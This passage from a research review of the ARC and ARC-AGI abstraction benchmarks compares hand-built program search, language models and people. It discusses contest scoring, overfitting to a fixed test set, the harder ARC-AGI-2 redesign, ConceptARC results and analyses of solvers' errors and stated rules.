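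Liukis's score was nearly twice Wind's, and the gap of 19 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two scores came from separate samples of 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points, a third of the gap. Liukis's nine-point lead over the 31% ensembles is more likely to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 6.7 points on the same assumption.

The contest conditions had also changed. Liukis had two guesses per test input, where Wind had three, but the 2024 rules allowed more computing time than earlier editions, which lets a search cover longer chains or a larger set of operations. ARC Prize argued in 2024 that brute-force search through a DSL could solve the whole benchmark if there were no limit on computing, and that this would not be very expensive for someone with a datacentre. No contest result has tested that claim, and more computing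 would not by itself supply missing primitives or weed out wrong programs that happen to fit the demonstrations.

### Five years on the same hundred tasks

All these scores come from a private set that has stayed the same since 2019. Contestants could submit a program, see its score, change the program and resubmit. Kaggle organisers usually guard against this by splitting the hidden data into one part for the scores contestants see during the contest and another for the final ranking.

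The 2020 contest had no such split. The Weights & Biases essay calls this the contest's one major flaw, because all 100 tasks counted towards the scores that contestants saw. They could guess what a hidden task might involve, write code for it and check whether the score went up. Even a contestant who wasn't trying to cheat would probably remove an added operation that didn't raise the score, since it used up scarce running time, so the hidden tasks gradually shaped the program.

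Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its program, each with an even chance of solving each of ten borderline tasks. An average version will solve five, but the best will typically solve about eight. By keeping that version, the team gains three points without improving the program. Real versions of one program are more alike than this, so the gain would usually be smaller, but only two points separated first place from third.

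According to the essay, the organisers replied that they were confident nobody could solve even 20 of the 100 tasks. The winner solved 21. The exact wording may not be reliable, because the essay is one contestant's recollection and also gives the wrong size for the corpus. As reported, the reply doesn't address the complaint. Contestants can still tune when scores are low, and tuning then has a proportionally larger effect, since three lucky tasks would be a seventh of the winning score.

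By 2024 the organisers had accepted much of the criticism. ARC Prize acknowledged that the private set was small and that there was some risk solvers had adapted to its particular tasks (overfitting). It estimated in a letter that there had been about 10,000 submissions in all. This looks low, since the same letter lists 17,789 entries in the 2024 contest alone, though perhaps many of these crashed before they received a score.

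The 2024 rerun of Wind's program is the best available check on how much feedback on the hidden tasks inflated its 2020 score. The program solved 17% of the semi-private tasks, which Wind could not have tuned it to because Chollet and colleagues introduced them only in mid-2024. The four-point drop could be due to chance, harder tasks, a mild effect of tuning or, if ARC Prize applied its 2024 limit on guesses, the loss of the third guess. If feedback had produced most of the original 21%, the program should have done much worse in the rerun, so the 2020 winning score looks roughly right.

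The later scores have had no comparable test. ARC Prize says it also ran armo's 2022 approach on the semi-private set, but its published table has no result for it, and its 2024 tables list only a private score for Liukis's entry. These solvers came after years of feedback on the same tasks, and the maker of an ensemble can also tune it by watching the score while choosing which programs to combine. The 31% and 40% scores may therefore overstate by a few points how well the same programs would do on new tasks of equal difficulty.

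ARC-AGI-2 has the split that contestants lacked in 2020. The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* describes 120 semi-private tasks, which supply the scores shown during the contest, and 120 separate private tasks. This split limits tuning but does little to reduce sampling error, which is still about 3.7 points for a program that solves 20% of such tasks. The Weights & Biases essay had proposed crowdsourcing more than 10,000 tasks. Testing on that many would reduce the error to 0.4 points, but Chollet has found even a few hundred good tasks slow and difficult to write.

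## A harder puzzle set built to resist brute-force search

Together, the 2020 teams solved 49% of the private set, mostly by brute-force program search. Chollet and colleagues infer that nearly half of the original puzzles might be solvable by exhaustive search, without any efficient abstract reasoning. They argue that more computing power helps solve such puzzles, and that solving them gives no information about progress towards general intelligence. They began work on a replacement in late 2021, and ARC Prize (2025) released it as ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025.

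The new set keeps the old format of coloured grids and demonstration pairs. It has 1,000 public training tasks and three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) of 120 tasks each. It can also test whether search succeeded on the old puzzles because they were open to it. If so, puzzles that resist search should lower the score of a program like Wind's much more than they lower the scores of people or of other kinds of solver.

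### How the designers chose and wrote the tasks

Published accounts differ on what ARC Prize did about tasks that search could solve. Land writes that it removed or redesigned evaluation tasks that were too vulnerable to brute force. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, write that it removed all of them. Chollet and colleagues list resistance to brute force among their design goals, but their paper doesn't describe a procedure for finding vulnerable tasks or say how many were dropped. If ARC Prize had run Wind's program on every candidate task and discarded the ones it solved, the program would score zero, but it still solves about two of the 120 semi-private tasks. The claim that all such tasks were removed is therefore too strong, and much of the resistance probably comes from the way people wrote the new tasks.

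One selection step did make the tasks harder for hand-built solvers. Reviewers compared the tasks that had passed human testing, looked for pairs that a single program would probably solve, and resolved every overlap. An operation that a programmer writes for one task is therefore less likely to help solve another.

The new tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts per task. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, well within the four operations that Wind's program could chain. Many ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules that interact. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. If each of these three parts took two of Wind's operations, the full chain would have six. There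 are about 8.2 trillion chains of that length, some 20,000 times the number of four-operation chains.

Other tasks require steps that depend on earlier steps. In Chollet and colleagues' example, the solver places objects one after another, and each object's position and orientation depend on where the previous one ended up. If the number of objects varies from grid to grid, no chain of fixed length can do this.

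Some rules also change with the context. In one task, the solver must pick out shapes and stack them on the left or right side of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. This again requires a conditional, which Wind's chains lack.

The designers also used symbols whose meaning is set within the task. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle containing a legend made of coloured blocks with holes in them. Each grey shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the block with the same number of holes, or vanishes if there is no such block. If one hole means red in the first demonstration and green in the second, "colour the one-hole shapes red" reproduces the first pair but fails on the second. Any other operation tied to a fixed colour would also fail, so the solver has to look up the colour in the legend each time.

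### Testing the puzzles on people

ARC Prize tested the candidate tasks on 407 people in San Diego between November 2024 and May 2025. Up to 34 at a time worked at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $150 for taking part and another $5 for each task they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% succeeded. Looking at an input for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship to how well people did.

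Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two attempts. They then divided the tasks among the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets.

They report that each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. They had removed the tasks that fewer than two people solved, so this shows that the puzzles are solvable but not that they are easy. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points to tasks on which only two to five of nine people found the intended answer, and suggests that some of these may have several valid answers. The filter would let many such tasks through. If 30% of people can solve a task and nine try it, at least two will succeed about 80% of the time. Across the final tasks, people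 solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted.

### The 2020 winner on the new puzzles

Chollet and colleagues published scores as of May 2025 for Wind's program and several newer systems on the semi-private sets of both benchmarks. The newer systems include the language model entry that won the 2024 contest for the ARChitects team, and commercial models from OpenAI (those with "o" in their names) and Anthropic (Claude).

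| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program (2020) | 17.0% | 1.6% | 9% |
| ARChitects (2024) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 4% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 6% |
| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | 6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 9% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% | 4% |

Wind's program lost nine-tenths of its score on the new puzzles, but every neural system lost at least as large a share. Two of the neural systems scored below Wind's program, though the differences amount to one or two tasks, and Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores under 5% as meaningful. In spring 2025 the new puzzles were too hard for every system in the table, so the scores could not show whether the puzzles were especially hard for brute-force search.

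Human accuracy is a better comparison, and it held steady. The 66% that people scored is close to the 64.2% that LeGris and colleagues measured on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, while the score of Wind's program fell to a tenth of its earlier level. This suggests that the redesign hurt search more than it hurt people, but the two groups of people worked under different conditions, and the new set excluded tasks that hardly anyone could solve. Some of the added difficulty also affects people, because the new puzzles take them longer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports averages of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, while Chollet and colleagues give 2.7 minutes for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

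A language-model system later scored far higher than any hand-built search has. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that it reached 87.22% on the contest leaderboard in 2026. Frieder's agents also write programs and test them on the demonstrations, so program synthesis can work on the new puzzles. The earlier searches failed on them using the particular operations that Wind and the other contestants had written, and whether better operations would help remains an open question.

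### An evolutionary solver with better primitives

Favole and colleagues tested this with FairlySymbolic, a C++ solver with no neural network. Like the second-place program of 2020, it uses an evolutionary search, but each candidate has three parts that evolve together. A parser divides the grid into objects and records how they relate, a program of at most five rules changes those objects, and a projector draws the result as a grid. Each rule selects some objects and acts on them, and can include a condition on how many objects it selected.

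In one ARC-AGI-1 task, for example, coloured dots have to move towards a grey bar until they touch it and then turn grey. FairlySymbolic found a parser that treats the bar and the dots as separate objects, and a program with two rules. One rule slides the smaller objects towards the largest until something blocks them, and the other recolours all the objects grey. Because the parser evolves too, the solver can treat touching cells as one object in one task and as several in another. Wind's program could not always make this choice correctly.

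Rather than rely on the number of correct cells, FairlySymbolic measures the distance *d* between its output and the correct one mainly by comparing objects:

*d* = *d*<sub>o</sub> + 0.3 *d*<sub>p</sub>, where *d*<sub>o</sub> = min(1, (*d*<sub>n</sub> + 2*d*<sub>m</sub> + *d*<sub>c</sub> + *d*<sub>s</sub> + 0.5*d*<sub>b</sub>) / 5.5)

Here *d*<sub>p</sub> is the share of wrong cells. The terms inside the bracket measure errors in the number of objects (*d*<sub>n</sub>), their overlap with the correct objects (*d*<sub>m</sub>), and their colour (*d*<sub>c</sub>), shape (*d*<sub>s</sub>), and position and size (*d*<sub>b</sub>). The distance is small if a program moves a square one cell too far, because the number, colour and shape are still correct, but much larger if the program deletes the square.

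This graded score helped FairlySymbolic solve more tasks. With two minutes per task, it solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It solved 153 when Favole and colleagues replaced the distance with a count of the demonstrations that a candidate reproduced exactly, and 107 when they used random candidates instead of evolution.

They then gave it up to 64 minutes per task. They count a task as fitted if a candidate reproduces every demonstration, and as solved if one of two guesses is right for every test input.

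| Task set | Tasks | Fitted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 training | 400 | 258 | 197 |
| ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation | 400 | 164 | 110 |
| ARC-AGI-2 training, tasks not in ARC-AGI-1 | 233 | 55 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation | 120 | 10 | 3 |

Favole and colleagues call FairlySymbolic's ARC-AGI-1 result comparable to that of Wind's program. This is generous for the public evaluation set, where FairlySymbolic solved 27.5% and Wind's program solved 39% when ARC Prize reran it. FairlySymbolic does better on the 160 object-based tasks that Xu and colleagues selected, where its first guess was right on 87 tasks, compared with 64 for Wind's program. On ARC-AGI-2, the two programs differ by about one task.

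An early version of FairlySymbolic solved only 36.9% of the test inputs in ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles that Moskvichev and colleagues grouped by concept. It did worst on concepts such as counting and ordering. The team used these failures to decide which primitives to add, until the solver had 55 types of action and solved 99.4% of ConceptARC. That score is weak evidence of generalisation, since the team had written the additions for those very puzzles. But the same additions raised the number of tasks solved on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set from 73 to 110. The number solved on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set stayed at three.

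Adding more operations could raise a solver's score a lot on the old puzzles, as the claim about brute force would predict, but a broad set of basic concepts did not help on the new ones, at least in this solver. Search time was not the main obstacle either, since raising the limit from 14 minutes to 64 let FairlySymbolic fit three more of the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks but solve none of them.

FairlySymbolic fails on the new puzzles mostly because it finds no program that fits, as happened on 110 of the 120 evaluation tasks. It found a fitting program for the other ten, but at least seven of those tasks remained unsolved. Longer programs are generally less reliable. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, FairlySymbolic solved 95% of the tasks it fitted with a one-rule program, but only 47% of those it fitted with four or more rules. Length alone may not be the cause, because harder tasks may need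 longer programs, and a larger space of programs also contains more that fit by accident. Either way, when a puzzle set requires long programs, the right program is harder to find and harder to tell from the wrong ones.

Legends cause a similar problem. ARC-AGI-1 already had a few tasks with legends, and on one of them FairlySymbolic reproduced both demonstrations with a series of selections and recolourings that did not use the legend. Its set of operations cannot directly represent a legend. Favole and colleagues think a solver may need to build and reuse larger concepts of its own to make progress on ARC-AGI-2.

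### AlexNot, and why hidden scores matter

AlexNot, another symbolic solver from 2026, by Nicky Case and Nora Danger, solved 16 of the 120 tasks (13.33%) in the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set without a neural network. It used about 30 seconds of processor time per task, while FairlySymbolic used more than an hour and solved three of the 120. Hand-built search can evidently solve some of the new puzzles, and the design of the search matters more than how long it runs.

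AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the data. A program that captures the rule is a short way of storing the demonstration outputs, because running it regenerates them. In the standard version, a program's score is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to correct its mistakes, and the lowest score wins. On a ten-by-ten grid, correcting one cell takes about 10 bits: 6.6 to identify the cell among 100 and 3.2 to choose among the nine other colours. A 12-bit program that gets two cells wrong therefore scores about 32 bits, which is worse than a 20-bit program without mistakes but better than a 40-bit one.

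AlexNot's score likewise combines error with complexity. Measuring error lets an evolutionary search give credit for answers that are nearly right, and measuring complexity helps it choose among programs that fit equally well. In the toy task with two-by-two grids, a search that prefers short programs would pick "fill the grid with the highest colour number", which is correct, over the longer version that looks only at the left column and fails the test. But which program is shorter always depends on the primitives the programmer supplied.

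Case and Danger guide AlexNot's search with pattern-matchers based on core knowledge, so it doesn't have to try changes blindly. AlexNot also keeps a range of programs as an approximate probability distribution over answers. In the usual conversion from length to probability, a program one bit shorter counts as twice as likely. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not argue for a return to purely symbolic AI.

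They describe AlexNot's 13.33% as comparable to the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Those entries scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, according to ARC Prize, so AlexNot would have come third. But the contest entries earned their scores on the private set, while AlexNot earned its score on tasks that are public, as are their answers.

ARC Prize expects scores on the three evaluation sets to differ by less than one percentage point, provided that the solver has not been fitted to the public tasks. A public score is hard to interpret when such fitting is possible. The sets were also matched largely on human results, and puzzles that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a search program. The sets differ in origin as well, because Chollet and colleagues put newly written tasks into the hidden sets where they could and kept previously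 published ones public.

The gap between public and semi-private scores varies among other solvers. FairlySymbolic scored 2.5% on both sets of ARC-AGI-2. Land's system, which uses language models, scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, a difference well within chance for sets of 120 tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, Wind's program scored less than half as much on the semi-private set as on the public evaluation set. A similar proportional drop would lower AlexNot's score from 13% to about 6%.

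Case and Danger do report a result on hidden tasks for AlexNot combined with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. AlexNot can run on all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on Kaggle's hardware, which leaves NVARC nearly all of the 12 hours. The ensemble scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's winning 24.0%. However, the leaderboard uses the semi-private tasks, while NVARC's winning score comes from the private ones. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of such a difference is about 5.8 points. The result suggests that AlexNot solves some hidden puzzles that NVARC misses, but a gain of this size could also come from the change of tasks.

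## Head-to-head tests of the Kaggle winners, language models and people

Search programs, language models and people have mostly been tested on different ARC tasks under different rules. In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues gave all three the same new puzzles, called ConceptARC, and the same number of guesses. They grouped the puzzles by the idea each one depends on, so the results can also show whether a solver that handles an idea in one puzzle can handle it in another.

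### The design of ConceptARC

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts that matter in Chollet's published tasks, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". For each concept, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote ten new tasks by hand, each with three test inputs, for a total of 30 test inputs per concept and 480 in all. They kept the tasks easy for people because many of Chollet's tasks are hard even for people, and because real progress can go unseen on a benchmark that almost no machine can solve.

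Tasks in the same group share an idea but little else. In one task about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape. In another, it must keep the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they are not. An operation written for the first task would not solve the other two.

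The team recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Most spent about 45 minutes on 17 tasks. Two tasks were for practice, and three were "minimal" tasks, the simplest versions of a concept the team could devise, included to check attention. Each person saw only one of a task's three test inputs. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 people who gave empty or nonsensical explanations and 12 who failed at least two of the three minimal tasks. Of the remaining 415, typically 8 to 14 tried each test input. The exclusions probably raised the human average a little.

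The team ran the published code of Wind's program and the second-place program from 2020. GPT-4 received the grids as rows of digits, in a plain prompt with no worked example. People and machines had three guesses per test input and needed one exact match.

### Results by concept

On average across the 16 concepts, people solved 91% of the test inputs, Wind's program 51%, the second-place program 28% and GPT-4 19%. The table shows the percentages for eight of the concepts.

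| Concept | People | First place, 2020 | Second place, 2020 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Above and below | 90 | 70 | 33 | 23 |
| Top and bottom, 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 |
| Inside and outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
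| Average of all 16 | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

People scored at least 83% on each of the 16 concepts, while Wind's program never reached 80%. Wind's program matched or beat GPT-4 on every concept. Its largest lead was on "extend to boundary", perhaps because a hand-built solver can extend a line with one operation, while GPT-4 had to place the line's cells one by one in rows of digits. The two tied on "copy". Each of Wind's operations changes a single grid as a whole, which may make it hard to copy an object to a place marked elsewhere in the grid.

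Small differences in the table, such as 23% versus 27%, could be due to chance, though the gap between 77% and 7% is far too large for that. With 30 test inputs, a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine points. The real uncertainty is larger, because three inputs that share a rule tend to be solved or missed together.

On ConceptARC, Wind's program led the other Kaggle program by an average of 23 points, whereas the contest could not separate the two. Both programs were about three years old when the ConceptARC puzzles appeared, so nobody could have tuned them to those puzzles.

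### Why uneven success counts against a solver

A solver can get a single task right without using the idea behind it. Moskvichev and colleagues found a few ConceptARC tasks whose correct answer is a copy of the test input, which the Kaggle programs sometimes submit by default. This shortcut is unlikely to work on all ten tasks in a group. Someone who understands "inside", for example, should be able to recolour the things inside a shape, remove them or count them. A solver that can do only one of these probably relies on something narrower, such as an operation that fills closed shapes.

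*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) reports that Wind's program solved 81% of the minimal tasks and 52% of the regular test inputs. (The figure for the regular inputs is a point higher than the average of the 16 concept scores.) GPT-4, with a better prompt than before, solved 69% of the minimal tasks and 33% of the regular ones. People scored 95% and 91%. Both machines could therefore often handle a concept in its simplest form, but they lost a third or more of their accuracy when the setting varied, while people lost hardly any.

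But uneven success doesn't show where a solver went wrong. Every task requires something besides its named concept, even if it's only drawing the answer. A program might correctly pick out the objects inside a shape and then lack an operation for the next step. The results suggest that a solver can't apply the concept wherever it comes up, though it may still grasp the concept in part.

### How people and the programs went wrong

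Moskvichev and colleagues also looked at a sample of wrong answers. Some people made careless slips, such as drawing a grid one row too large, and some gave up and submitted a blank grid or a copy of the input. Others clearly understood the idea but misapplied it. In one "extend to boundary" task, a person correctly extended the line to the edge but also turned the original object into a solid rectangle. The answer from Wind's program to the same test input showed no sign of extending a line. Johnson and colleagues had earlier seen the same contrast between people and Wind's program on 40 of Chollet's own tasks.

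These examples suggest that all-or-nothing scoring understates how often people find the rule. They are weaker evidence about the programs, because Moskvichev and colleagues did not count the errors of each type. A search program can also find nearly the right rule but produce an answer that doesn't look close to the correct one, as in the invented puzzle about the largest object.

### Fuller prompts and pictures

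The 2023 test may have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because the prompt included little explanation of the task and the model saw only digits, while people saw coloured pictures. Mitchell and colleagues addressed both issues later that year.

Their new prompt gave detailed instructions and a solved example, and after a wrong answer they asked GPT-4 for a different one, up to the usual three guesses. GPT-4's score rose from 19% to 33%, ahead of the second-place program. Part of the rise may have little to do with the instructions, since GPT-4 had already scored 25% with the old prompt at a setting that makes its answers more varied. Its score rose from 7% to 20% on "extend to boundary" and from 23% to 37% on "copy", where it beat Wind's program. Wind's program still led on 12 of the 16 concepts and tied on three.

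Mitchell and colleagues gave the 48 minimal test inputs as pictures to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It could not reliably turn a picture into digits, so they asked it to describe the answer in words. It solved 23% with a worked example in the prompt and 25% without one, while GPT-4 solved 69% of the same puzzles as text. Several of GPT-4V's wrong descriptions contained details from the worked example. So the text format was not what held the language models back in 2023. The image results are harder to interpret, because Mitchell and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if GPT-4V found the rule but described the grid inaccurately.

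### Which ARC tasks each solver got right

Two solvers with similar scores may solve quite different tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee examined this on the 800 public ARC tasks, using Wind's program, GPT-4 and their own adaptation of DreamCoder, a program synthesiser. DreamCoder searches for programs in a DSL, which here had 77 primitives, and uses a neural network to choose which programs to try first. It trains the network on puzzles it generates by running random programs, and it turns combinations that recur in its solutions into new primitives. GPT-4's three guesses for each task were its answers to the original task, a rotated version, and a version with rows and columns swapped.

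| Solver | Public training tasks solved, out of 400 | Public evaluation tasks solved, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's program | 209 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| DreamCoder | 70 | 18 |
| DreamCoder and GPT-4 together | 129 | 35 |
| All three together | 228 | 161 |

Wind's program scored far higher than the other systems, but its score on the evaluation tasks overstates its ability. Most of the other systems solved two to four times as many training tasks as evaluation tasks, while Wind's solved only 1.3 times as many. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee point out that Wind had developed its operations from hand-made solutions to 100 of the evaluation tasks.

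The paper measures the overlap between two solvers as the number of training tasks both solved divided by the number the weaker one solved. The overlap between DreamCoder and Wind's program was 94%, as Wind's program solved all but four of DreamCoder's 70 tasks. The overlap between DreamCoder and GPT-4 was only 37%, or 26 tasks. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have had about 15 tasks in common, so the two had somewhat similar strengths, but each solved many tasks that the other missed.

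The high overlap between the two search programs arose partly because Bober-Irizar and Banerjee had modelled some of DreamCoder's primitives on Wind's. GPT-4 had little overlap with them, which made it useful in an ensemble. Together, the three solvers solved 19 more training tasks than Wind's program alone. DreamCoder can account for at most four of these, so GPT-4 must have solved at least 15 that Wind's program missed. On the harder evaluation tasks, the ensemble solved only one more than Wind's program.

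DreamCoder failed mostly because it found no program that fitted the examples. It found one for 98 of the 800 tasks, and 88 of those programs also got the test right. These figures date from before language models overtook hand-built search, but they show that the two methods had different strengths even when GPT-4 solved far fewer tasks.

### Reasoning models that state their rules

By 2025 the leading language models were reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs, with one guess per input. With the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 solved 77%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 66% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 60%. Claude's score rises to 73% if correct grids in the wrong format count. All three did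 better with one guess than Wind's program did with three. People solved 73% on their first guess, according to unpublished data from the 2023 study.

The models also had to state their rule in words, as people had done in 2023 after each correct answer. Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three kinds: those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fit the demonstrations but rely on some other pattern, and those that don't fit. In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The rule fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer on the test. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels that someone looking at the picture would never see.

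The next table shows the kinds of rules behind the correct answers, in per cent. The models worked from text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with 9% for people. The human figure leaves out the 19% of correct answers whose explanations were missing or too unclear to classify. The comparison covers only correct answers because nobody collected rules for people's wrong answers.

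A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the rule matched the model's output grid in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. Sorting the rules into categories required judgement, and four team members who sorted the same 192 rules agreed with one another 85% of the time on average. When each model tried 48 of the test inputs three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of those inputs, although the overall share of rules in each category hardly changed.

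Unintended rules were especially common on "top and bottom, 3D", where the solver has to work out which shape in a stack lies above or below the others. They made up 71% of the models' rules for this concept that fitted the demonstrations. In one task, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This happened to work on every grid in the task, but would fail if the bottom shape were more compact. The demonstrations can't rule out such rules, just as they can't rule out the wrong chains that Wind's program sometimes finds.

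With pictures and no Python code, the three models solved 4% to 6% of the test inputs. Code raised o3's score to 29%, because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids. Even so, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the inputs, and Gemini did so for 24% while solving only 6%. The models often misread a grid's size or put objects in slightly the wrong place, so their scores on pictures understate how often they found the rule. On text, they sometimes reached a correct answer with an unintended rule.

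People might also use the colour numbers if they saw digits instead of pictures, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues tested how much a later model, GPT-5.2, depends on the digits by replacing each with a symbol such as "?" or "&". On the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, its score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that the model has adapted too closely to the usual format, but the experiment does not rule out that strings of punctuation are simply harder for a language model to read.

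### More tests of the same rule

ConceptARC has only three test inputs per task, which gives little evidence of how reliably a solver applies a rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore built a generator that produces new tasks for the same 16 concepts. They used it to make 100 tasks per concept, each with ten test inputs, and checked all 1,600 tasks by hand. They tested eight language models whose weights anyone can download, so stronger commercial models might do better.

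The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks, so on some tasks it applied a rule reliably. On most of the others it got some inputs right and some wrong. It may have found only part of the rule, or found the whole rule and made mistakes writing out the grids. Flawed puzzles are unlikely to be the main cause, since on 69% of the tasks every input was solved by at least one model.

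The new set also shows how much a concept's score depends on how the tasks are built. In the 2025 study, o3 solved 80% of the "count" inputs, well above people's 61% on the first guess. On the new tasks, "count" was Qwen's worst concept, at 33%. The tasks differ as well as the models. In the original set, the answer is often a small, separate bar whose length gives the number, while the new tasks require the solver to draw the count over the input grid. A low score on "count" may therefore reflect trouble with drawing more than with counting, which supports the caution about uneven success.

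Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activity on different tasks. Two tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, usually produced more similar activity than two that did not. In the layer where the effect was strongest, this held for 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Grouping the tasks by ConceptARC's concepts instead gave 65%. The model thus seems to organise the puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by ideas such as "inside", somewhat as a hand-built DSL does. It is unknown whether the model uses this organisation to find its answers.

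In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked whether a model that solves an ARC task can use the rule in other ways. They gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, five further tests on each of the 400 public training tasks. A model had to write the rule as a program, judge whether new input-output pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the ordinary way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%.

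Some of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues also report no human scores on the five tests, so we can't conclude from the drop that people understand these rules more completely than the models do.

Some of the faulty pairs in the experiment contained wrong answers that people had given in the H-ARC study, and these were generally the hardest for the models to reject. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of them as correct, compared with 2% of the pairs made by running a correct program with a piece removed. This fits the earlier observation that people's wrong answers often come close to the rule.

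### Errors rebuilt as programs

The 2023 comparison of errors relied on people's impressions of a sample. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues examined thousands of wrong answers by searching for a program that would produce each one exactly. They started from the correct programs that came with Hodel's arc-dsl. Because arc-dsl does not cover the public evaluation tasks, they had a language model write correct programs for most of them.

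The search also uses a language model, which receives the correct program and a wrong answer and proposes changes to at most eight lines. A computer then runs each altered program and keeps it only if its output matches the wrong answer or, on larger grids, differs from it by at most two cells. In one task, the solver has to colour the odd one out red and the other shapes blue. The most common wrong answer comes from a program that colours the rightmost shape red, which works for the first two demonstrations but not for the third.

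LeGris and colleagues applied the method to 7,402 wrong attempts from H-ARC, after removing blank grids, copies and answers only a cell or two off. For 49% of the attempts, they found a matching program within a few changed lines of the correct rule. The rest may have needed longer changes or followed no clear rule. The method also tends to miss rules more elaborate than the correct one, because it replaces lines but does not add them.

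The programs behind the errors were shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on average for the training tasks. The method tends to shorten programs anyway, but only by 5% when LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers. Another language model sorted the errors by type. The most common type, at 45%, was using the right operation with the wrong property, such as "rightmost" instead of "odd one out". On 148 artificial errors of known type, the whole procedure identified the type correctly in 65% to 76% of cases, so the 45% figure is approximate.

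LeGris and colleagues suggest that people often settle for a simple rule that explains enough of what they see. This is consistent with the 21% of matched errors whose programs reproduce some but not all of the demonstrations. But about 77% of the matched errors have programs that reproduce none, and a person who had checked such a rule against even one demonstration would have noticed that it failed. Some of these people may have found the right rule and applied only part of it, or the reconstructed program may not be the rule they had in mind.

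Only 1.7% of the matched errors have programs that reproduce every demonstration but get the test wrong. Wind's program, by contrast, often failed this way on the object-based tasks that Xu and colleagues selected.

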